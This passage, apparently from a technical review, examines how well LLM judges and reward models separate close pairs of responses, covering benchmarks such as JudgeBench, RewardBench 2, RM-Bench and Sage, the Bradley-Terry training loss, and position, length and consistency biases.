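The effect of response order suggests why the benchmarks differ. Most judges changed their verdicts with response order more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the average rate was 17.3% on JudgeBench and 9.9% on MT-Bench. For Opus and Gemini, the rates were lower on JudgeBench (2.2% and 2.0%) than on MT-Bench (3.8% and 3.5%), so JudgeBench's hard pairs appear to be easier for them than MT-Bench's pairs. A judge that can find the error in a JudgeBench pair has a clear reason to choose the other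 response, whichever comes first. MT-Bench includes chat responses of similar quality, where even an excellent judge may have little reason to prefer one.

### A fixed test gets easier

Opus 4.6 scores 95% on JudgeBench, which shows that it can tell right answers from wrong ones when GPT-4o wrote both. But Opus is much stronger than GPT-4o, so this result doesn't show how well a judge does on answers from a model as strong as itself or stronger. The closest evidence on evenly matched judges is still the 44.8% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in 2024 on pairs of its own answers.

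Some of the improvement may also come from models having seen the test in training. The pairs have been public since 2024, and so have many of the questions they are based on. Tan and colleagues chose LiveBench and LiveCodeBench partly because the questions were new and models were unlikely to have trained on them, but each new generation of models is more likely to have done so.

Pairing correct and incorrect answers from the same 2026 model would make the pairs hard to judge again, but no published set seems to do this. It would also require harder questions. Of the 1,400 exam questions, GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to only 233. A current model would probably do so on fewer still, and a larger share of those might be ambiguously worded questions whose right answer is debatable.

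JudgeBench-Pro, a newer benchmark, makes the judge's task harder in another way, with 1,178 pairs altered to trigger judges' known biases. Li and colleagues used it alongside the original 350 pairs. Among the measures available for both sets, accuracy in both orders fell the most. The drop shows that misleading presentation can still cause judges to err, but it doesn't show whether they can detect subtler errors.

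*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on a different task, deciding whether AI agents have called software tools correctly. It has 3,808 workflows at several levels of difficulty, written by several generators. On the hard ones, every judge levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy without a reference answer, and frontier judges were only marginally better than the others. Even with a reference answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B agreed on only 70.4% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.225. These results make it a harder test than JudgeBench is now. But it doesn't pair a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so it can't show whether the best judges would still do well on such pairs if the answers came from a model as strong as the judges.

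## Reward models and trained judges on hard pairs

Most of the judges discussed so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Developers also train smaller models specifically for judging, usually on pairs of responses in which one is labelled better. The distinctions these models learn to make depend on how the responses in those pairs differ.

### What a preference pair teaches

A reward model gives each response a score, but its training data don't say what the score should be. They say only which of two responses is better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual way of learning from such data, which uses a 1952 formula by Bradley and Terry. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

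P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which for a single pair is

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

Both formulas depend only on the lead, the preferred response's score minus the other's. The slope of the loss is 1 − P, so a pair pushes the model hard while the lead is small and hardly at all once it is large:

| Lead of the preferred response | P | Loss | Push towards a larger lead |
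|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A model learns little about small quality gaps from pairs with large ones, because a crude feature is enough to separate the two responses. Suppose a training pair consists of the correct solution to the counting problem (243) and the one that contradicts itself (126). The model can learn to score the correct solution much higher just by penalising contradictions. After that, the pair has almost no effect on training, and the model has not needed to learn to look for missing cases. It may then give the coherent solution that ends at 234 the same score as the correct one.

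Adding closer pairs to the training data helps only if their labels are good. If people pick the better of two close responses 55% of the time, the training loss is lowest when the reward model scores that response 0.2 higher, and a single label gives almost no information about which response is better. Distinguishing such a preference from a coin flip with reasonable confidence would take roughly 800 labels. Answer keys avoid this problem, which is one reason studies of hard pairs rely on maths and exam questions.

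### RewardBench and its harder successor

RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, consists of pairs of responses, and the best open reward models now score about 95% on it. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Guessing therefore succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

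Some of that drop must come from the format, since a model has to rank the good response above three bad ones and can get any of those comparisons wrong. Malik and colleagues don't separate this effect from that of harder responses, but scores collected in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough estimate. Eight older open reward models in that comparison average 92.6% on RewardBench and 70% on RewardBench 2.

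A model that ranks 92.6% of pairs correctly prefers the bad response 7.4% of the time. With three bad responses, it would fail at most 3 × 7.4%, or 22.2%, of the time, so the format alone could not push its score below 77.8%. The remaining drop of about eight points must have another cause, presumably harder material.

The format's actual effect is probably smaller than that limit allows. Under the earlier model with normally distributed scores, 92.6% on pairs corresponds to 83% with four responses, and 70% with four responses corresponds to about 86% on pairs. So a headline drop of more than 22 points may amount to only about seven on a like-for-like basis. (These averages include the sixth domain, Ties, which has its own scoring rule.)

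Scores also differ widely between domains that share the four-response format, as this selection from Malik and colleagues' results shows:

| Model | Overall | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 84.6% | 77.6% | 66.3% |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 87.2% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
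| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 75.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 86.2% | 89.5% | 82.7% | 74.9% | 41.9% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 90.3% | 96.4% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 41.9% |

In the Focus domain, the bad responses answer a slightly different question, and the leading model picks the good one 98.4% of the time. In the domain for precise instructions, one model wrote all four responses, and only the good one obeys a constraint such as ending every sentence with an emoji. There, the leading model picks the good one only 66.3% of the time. The format can't explain that difference. The closeness of the responses may not explain all of it either, because checking every sentence for an emoji is a different skill from noticing a change of subject.

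The table's top score, 84.1%, is the highest overall score Malik and colleagues report, and it would correspond to about 93% on pairs. Their prompted judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

In the factuality domain, the researchers had a model plant subtle mistakes in some of the bad responses, while others contained mistakes that models had made unprompted. Reward models did worse on the unprompted mistakes. Even these may be easier than average, because the researchers kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which response was accurate. That check removed about 30% of the items, probably including many of the subtlest.

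RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-N selection, at least with a weak generator. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the selected responses. The 16 candidates for each prompt came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators, but so many of the candidates these produced were correct that the choice of reward model made too little difference to measure. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a high score helps when nearly all the candidates are good.

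### Hard pairs, style and human preferences

JudgeBench gives reward models harder material but still only two responses to compare. The reward models that Tan and colleagues tested on it in 2024 scored 59% to 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Liu and colleagues list similar scores for most of the eight older models, which average 65% on JudgeBench and 92.6% on RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
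|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 66.5% | 69.2% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1% | 71.8% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2% | 61.3% | 74.4% | 67.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

The smallest of the newer models, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores lower on RewardBench than all eight older ones but beats seven of them on JudgeBench. A developer who chose by RewardBench score would have picked the wrong model for hard pairs. More generally, Liu and colleagues found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% didn't reliably come with gains on other benchmarks.

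JudgeBench is still hard for reward models like Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which gets 73.4%, far below the roughly 95% that Claude Opus 4.6 would get under comparable scoring. The reward model is much smaller, and it scores responses without writing out any reasoning. The lack of reasoning probably matters most on questions where the judge has to work out the answer.

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yantao Liu and colleagues, tests whether a reward model weights substance above style. It varies the length and style of responses as well as their content. In the counting problem, for example, the wrong solution might have headings and a long explanation while the correct one is a few plain lines. A reward model that has learned to favor headings will then score the wrong solution higher. That learned preference is the fixed bias in the earlier model of pairwise choice.

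Older reward models often scored close to chance on RM-Bench's coding questions. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results in which four of them score between 49.3% and 56.9%. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, though. Chen and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 61.0% on RM-Bench overall, while Liu and colleagues list it at 74.5%, perhaps because the versions or prompts differed.

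Some evidence seems to suggest that harder material doesn't always make judging harder. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes real users' preferences from Chatbot Arena. Reward models' agreement with those preferences barely differed between hard and easy prompts.

But a hard prompt doesn't necessarily produce two close responses. One may be excellent and the other useless, while on an easy prompt both are usually fine, so difficulty could even make the choice easier. Users' votes can also be wrong, and if users and reward models overlook the same errors on hard prompts, their agreement won't drop. The result is good evidence against treating hard prompts as a stand-in for hard pairs, but it doesn't show that reward models can separate close responses.

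### Judges trained on yesterday's responses

A trained judge may also have trouble as generators improve, because it learned from older models' responses. To test how much this matters, Singh and colleagues drew 20 responses per question from each of nine open-weight models, using the olympiad-style maths problems in DeepScaleR and the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro.

On DeepScaleR, the weak generators (such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) answered 17% to 26% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and the strong generators (such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 42% to 50%. Each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator, as in JudgeBench. The weak and strong sets used the same questions, so any difference in difficulty between the sets can't be due to the questions.

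Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o wrote judgments of the training pairs, some right and some wrong according to the answer key. The researchers then used three recipes:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour GPT-4o's correct judgments over its incorrect ones.
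- The third recipe combines the two.

None of the training responses came from the judge's own model family, a useful precaution against the similarity effect.

The table gives consistent accuracy on DeepScaleR questions that the judges hadn't seen in training.

| Judge and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
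|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
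| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on weak responses scored lower on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong responses instead raised accuracy on strong responses in every case, by up to 7.6 points. In the raw scores, that largest gain is for Ministral 8B with the combined recipe, although the study's text attributes it to Mistral 24B with DPO. With 2,500 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence individually, but their direction is the same in every case.

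Eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses did worse on weak ones, which are supposed to be easier. A mismatch between training and test responses apparently reduces accuracy whether the test responses are stronger or weaker than the training ones. Lower accuracy on strong responses therefore doesn't by itself show that strong generators' errors are harder to detect.

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. Suppose that a mismatch causes the same loss in either direction and that strong responses are somewhat harder for every judge. The weak-trained judges' average loss on strong responses, 3.6 points, is then the mismatch loss plus the extra difficulty. The strong-trained judges' average loss on weak responses, 1.6 points, is the mismatch loss minus the extra difficulty. The mismatch would therefore account for 2.6 points and the extra difficulty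 for 1.0.

On MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral models, the losses were about one point in both directions. By the same calculation, the mismatch explains essentially all of that loss, and the strong generators' responses were no harder to judge.

The untrained models are better evidence that strong responses are harder to judge, because they had no judging data that could differ from the test responses. On DeepScaleR, they scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses. But their scores ranged from 28% to 41%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. A small change in how often they chose the same response in both orders could produce that difference without any change in their ability to find errors.

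All these drops are much smaller than the fall in error detection that Zhou and colleagues found. One reason could be that a judge's leniency towards a strong generator doesn't affect its choice between two of that generator's responses. The gap therefore fits the suspicion that growing leniency explains much of Zhou and colleagues' result, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges, generators and questions.

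A judge's accuracy often depended more on whether it had trained on the question than on who wrote the response. Mistral 24B, trained on strong responses with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on new responses to questions from its training set and 71.1% on new questions. It may have learned the answers to the training questions, which would let it judge a response by its final answer without finding the error. Testing a trained judge on questions from its training set will therefore probably overestimate its accuracy.

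Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges trained on weak responses and trained them further on strong ones. They conclude that this gives a more balanced judge, but on new questions, Mistral 24B's gap between weak and strong responses narrowed mainly because it got worse at judging the weak ones. Its accuracy on weak responses fell from 68.6% to 66.8%, while its accuracy on strong responses rose only from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% for the judge trained on strong responses from the start. Ministral 8B showed much the same pattern, and only Llama 3.1 8B gained noticeably on strong responses, by 3.3 points.

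### Training on the pairs a model gets wrong

If a reward model no longer learns from easy pairs, one remedy is to find harder ones. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked, then searched a large pool for similar pairs to add to the training data. For each pair the model got wrong, they took up to eight similar pairs. For each pair it got right, they took 8 × (1 − P), rounded up, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct choice. That is four pairs at P = 0.6 and one at P = 0.9.

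A group of language models labelled the new pairs, guided by similar examples that people had labelled. After eight rounds, the researchers used the resulting reward model to help select and relabel data on a much larger scale, producing 26 million training pairs. The newer models' gains on JudgeBench and RM-Bench show that better training data can help with hard pairs, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from seeking out the model's mistakes, because the data were also far more plentiful and more carefully checked.

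In RIGHTDIFF, Chen and colleagues' method, the judge first lists the differences between the two responses and labels each as material or immaterial. In the counting problem, a missing case would be material and an extra heading immaterial. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against each criterion and picks a winner.

The judge first trains on examples of such evaluations written by a larger model. The larger model writes the criteria from the list of differences, without seeing the responses, so that it can't simply invent criteria to justify a favourite. The judge then practises on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly between two and six times out of eight. These pairs are near the limit of its ability, chosen on much the same principle as JudgeBench's questions.

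The reward in this second stage is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second measures how well the differences and criteria match reference evidence from the larger model's evaluations. A right verdict for the wrong reasons therefore gets little reward, and a wrong verdict gets none, whatever its reasons.

When trained without the second factor, the 8-billion-parameter judge improved on RewardBench, from 84.2% to 85.4%, but fell on RM-Bench, from 73.5% to 71.8%. The share of correct verdicts that lacked matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Rewarding only correct verdicts seems to have taught the judge shortcuts that work on easy pairs and fail when style and substance conflict. With both factors, it scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and the share of correct verdicts without matching evidence fell to 5.1%.

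The training partly explains the last of these figures, since it rewarded agreement with the same kind of evidence. The RM-Bench scores are more convincing because they depend only on the final verdict. Chen and colleagues also tested the judge on pairs from HelpSteer3 that human annotators had agreed on. It picked the preferred response 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% after training on verdicts alone. But the pairs annotators agree on are likely to be the clearer ones.

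Chen and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results among open reward models for RIGHTDIFF, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench, well above RIGHTDIFF built on a model of the same size. Skywork-Reward-V2 also had vastly more training data, so RIGHTDIFF may still be more efficient. On RM-Bench's maths questions, JudgeLRM, another trained judge of the same size, scores 86.4% to RIGHTDIFF's 75.9%. When the decisive difference between two responses is a mistake in the reasoning, listing differences may be less useful than working through the problem.

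### Separating excellent from merely good

Whether a reward model needs to tell two very good responses apart depends on its use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best responses are the most harmful when the model's scores train a generator. Their argument starts from the standard result for such training. If the starting generator gives a response probability π₀ and the reward model gives it a score r, the ideal trained generator gives it a probability proportional to

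π₀ · exp(r/β).

The constant β controls how closely the trained generator has to stay to the original. A small β allows it to move further. To simplify, Zhang and colleagues replace true quality with a response's rank among the original generator's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that the reward model's scores have the same even spread but may put responses in the wrong order. If f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of a response with score u, the average true rank after training is

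∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

The factor exp(u/β) gives the highest scores nearly all the weight. With β = 0.01, a perfect reward model brings the average rank to 0.99. A reward model that reverses the order of the bottom tenth does just as well, because the trained generator almost never produces those responses. If the reward model reverses the top tenth, the average falls to 0.91.

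With β = 0.1, the same reversal at the top lowers the average only from 0.90 to 0.89, so the problem appears mainly when training optimizes hard for the reward. Complete reversal is also a severe assumption. A judge that can't separate the best responses would more likely order them at random, which would give an average of about 0.95 at β = 0.01. The gap between 0.95 and 0.99 may matter little if those responses differ only in polish, but on a hard problem it could be the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

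Such top responses are rare in the generator's own output, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. Training a reward model directly on these responses could make it favour those models' style, so they have GPT-4.1 write a list of criteria for each prompt instead. GPT-4.1 then compares two responses and adds or refines criteria to capture the difference between them. In the repeated version, it compares the two responses that score highest under the current list, so that each round compares strong responses that are closer in quality. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checks which criteria a response meets, and the response's reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

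They used these rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared the result with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| How GPT-4.1 refined the criteria | General prompts | LMArena | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
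| One pair of great responses | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of great, more diverse responses | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The order is the same on all four sets of prompts, although most single steps are within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 also wrote the criteria, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to its own preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement to test the refinement without a conflict between two judges' preferences. The health model also improved from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, so the gain isn't only a better fit to GPT-4.1's preferences.

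The comparison between good and great pairs changes the quality of the responses, not the distance between them. The good pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the great ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two responses from either model may be equally close. The experiment therefore supports training on better responses, but it doesn't show that training on close pairs works better than training on distant pairs of the same quality. A direct test would compare pairs of two great responses with pairs of one great and one mediocre response, using the same number of each.

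Malik and colleagues' training experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy sometimes matters less than this theory implies. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with reward models that scored from about 50% to 69% on RewardBench 2. When the reward model came from the same line of models as the generator and had been trained on similar prompts, the resulting generators scored within about a point of each other on standard tests. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2, at 69% to 73%, but produced generators that were three to six points worse. The training may not have gone far enough for mistakes in ranking the best responses to matter, or the benchmark's average may be a poor measure of how well a reward model ranks the best responses of the specific generator being trained.

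## Forced choices between two good responses

When two responses are both good, researchers often have no answer key showing which is better. They can still check whether a judge's choices are consistent by repeating a comparison, swapping the order of the responses, or testing whether the judge's choices among several responses form a ranking.

Suppose a judge compares three correct solutions to the counting problem. It prefers A to B because A sets out its cases more clearly, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C explains more. No ranking fits all three choices. The judge may be guessing, or it may be applying a different standard to each pair. Either way, it hasn't found a stable difference in quality among the three.

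A single set of three responses is a weak test, because a judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle only 25% of the time. Larger sets are a much better test. Six responses make 15 pairs, and coin flips on all of them would form a coherent ranking only about 2% of the time.

### Agreement and the gap between models

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had six models answer 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4's agreement with the human voters rose with the difference between two models' win rates, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

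GPT-4 probably has more difficulty with close pairs than the plot suggests. The plot includes only votes in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, and the researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. So the 70% covers only comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the same answer in both orders. But some of the disagreement comes from the people, who agreed with one another on about 81% of such votes overall.

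GPT-4 could have come close to its near-perfect agreement on unequal models just by favouring the stronger model, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Stephan and colleagues found a similar trend on maths problems, where their judges tended to favour the stronger model. When exactly one of two answers was right, the gap in ability between the models that wrote them explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

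Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on near-equal pairs, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. The researchers acknowledge that even people sometimes couldn't tell these answers apart. GPT-4 was more consistent when the models differed more in ability, with 67.5% consistency for GPT-3.5 against Claude v1, 73.8% for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna 13B, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA 13B.

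### Six answers from one model

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of test into a benchmark called Sage. It has 650 questions, most from RewardBench 2 and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. The judge may call a tie.

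Sage measures consistency in two ways. One is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy sets, the six answers come from six models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard sets, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. People took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare a hard pair and 7.3 minutes to compare an easy one.

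| Judge | Verdict changed with order, easy sets | Verdict changed with order, hard sets | Changes needed for a ranking, hard sets (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 |

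According to the study's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 in the study, was inconsistent on 43.6% of hard pairs. People were inconsistent on 33%, although different people judged the two orders.

The hard sets don't seem to be hard because of Gemini's writing style. Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write a new version of the sets and retested one judge, Qwen3-4B, which was inconsistent on 38.6% of the new pairs and 38.8% of the originals.

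The two measures capture nearly the same thing. If a judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, at least one of its two verdicts has to change to fit a ranking. These reversals account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes that Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed, and for 6.54 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.70. Preferences that stay the same after a swap therefore nearly always fit a single ranking, and cycles like the one with A, B and C are rare among them. Someone who showed each pair only once would probably see more cycles, because choices that depend on order would look like real preferences.

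That may be why other researchers consider cycles a serious problem. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for them in comparisons among three models, with both large and small gaps in ability. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the cycles in GPT-4's preferences significant and notes that six prompt templates had done little to reduce them.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their standards from pair to pair. To test this, they had the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Order inconsistency fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. Shifting standards may therefore explain part of the problem, but most of the inconsistency remained.

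### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

A verdict that changes when the order of the answers is swapped might have changed even if the order had stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. When the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

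On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair, a share Yagubyan calls the flip rate. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on ten, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, two runs of the comparison will disagree 32% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero, which minimises randomness in a model's choice of words, reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small technical variations in OpenAI's service. But the procedure also randomised the order of the answers between repeats, so position bias could be responsible. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, one pair still had a flip rate of 50%, about what a judge would produce by always choosing the answer shown first.

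Yagubyan also tried a slightly reworded prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

The judges often picked winners even though their scores for the two answers barely differed. The average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices amplify differences in quality that don't exist, but the scores don't quite support this. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the averages of 50 scores for two equal answers would typically differ by about 0.1. The gaps are two to four times as large, which suggests that the judges also scored one answer higher on at least some pairs.

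Feng and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between judges' scores and choices. On the hard sets, each judge's scores agreed with its direct comparisons on at most 41.5% of pairs, perhaps because many of the scores were identical.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict gives a more stable result, but some pairs need many trials. A single verdict matched the majority of Yagubyan's 50 trials 86.6% of the time, a majority of three matched it about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 95%. On the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 trials to reach even 90%. Yagubyan counts verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but the majority is only the verdict the judge gives most often. If that verdict is driven by the responses' position or length, more trials won't correct it.

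### Answers that are equal by design

Sage's hard sets and Yagubyan's pairs don't include a measure of how much the answers really differ. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on answers built to have known differences. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in darkness. The equivalent for a judge is a preference between two blank or identical answers. Llama 3.1 8B named a winner in 67% of such comparisons, while Qwen2.5 14B and 32B never did.

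The researchers then wrote answers to ten tasks, each with five required elements. Two answers that covered the same elements in different words counted as equal. The judges compared 60 such pairs in both orders and could call a tie.

| Judge | Chose the same answer in both orders | Chose the same position in both orders | Named a winner in only one order | Called a tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
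| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45% | 53% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 8% | 35% | 57% |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model named a winner almost every time. Llama nearly always chose by position, while the Qwen model consistently preferred one wording on almost half of the pairs. Those preferences may not be mistakes, because one wording can be clearer than another. Usami and colleagues treat wording as irrelevant only because they define quality by the number of required elements.

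In the other part of the test, one answer had one to five more elements than the other. The researchers matched the answers' lengths so that a judge couldn't succeed just by picking the longer one. When the difference was one element, Llama chose the fuller answer 61% of the time. It needed a difference of four elements to reach 75%, and with five it was right in all 20 comparisons.

The same judge therefore relied almost entirely on position when the answers were equal and not at all when they differed greatly. If it chose by position whenever it detected no difference in substance, its 61% means it detected the difference in only about 22% of the closest pairs.

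Qwen2.5 32B was much more sensitive. When one answer had one extra element, it chose that answer 94% of the time and called a tie otherwise. A stricter instruction to call ties stopped it from picking winners between equal answers, but it then detected only 50% of the one-element differences.

The tasks are artificial and there are only ten, so these rates may not apply to ordinary answers. But because the researchers controlled how much the responses differed in substance, the experiment is better evidence than the MT-Bench plot that position matters more as that difference shrinks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality.

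### Position, length and style

The preferred position depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts summary comparisons in which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the summaries. In 794 of its 908 such cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, in 83% of its 329 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases and a weaker preference for the second position.

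Yagubyan reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, saying it chose the first answer in 72% of pairs. However, the study uses "A" for both the answer shown first and the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own model family's writing.

Changing the prompt can also reverse a position bias. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that ChatGPT tends to prefer the second position, but in Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, strongly favoured the first. When the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt, the model favoured the second. Claude v1's apparent preference for the first position weakened and changed direction when they renamed the assistants, so it was largely a preference for the label "Assistant A". A correction based on one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

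Newer models do better on average. Norman and colleagues found less position bias in frontier and reasoning models than in small, cheap ones, though it didn't disappear.

Length can also decide a close comparison. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. All three had correctly called a tie when the answers were identical, so passing that test is a poor guide to how a judge handles answers that differ only superficially. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no preference for longer responses in one of its four judges, Skywork.

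Style is hard to separate from quality. Preferring clear writing is reasonable when two answers are equally correct, but it becomes a problem when the judge treats fluency as a sign of correctness.

### Consistent but wrong

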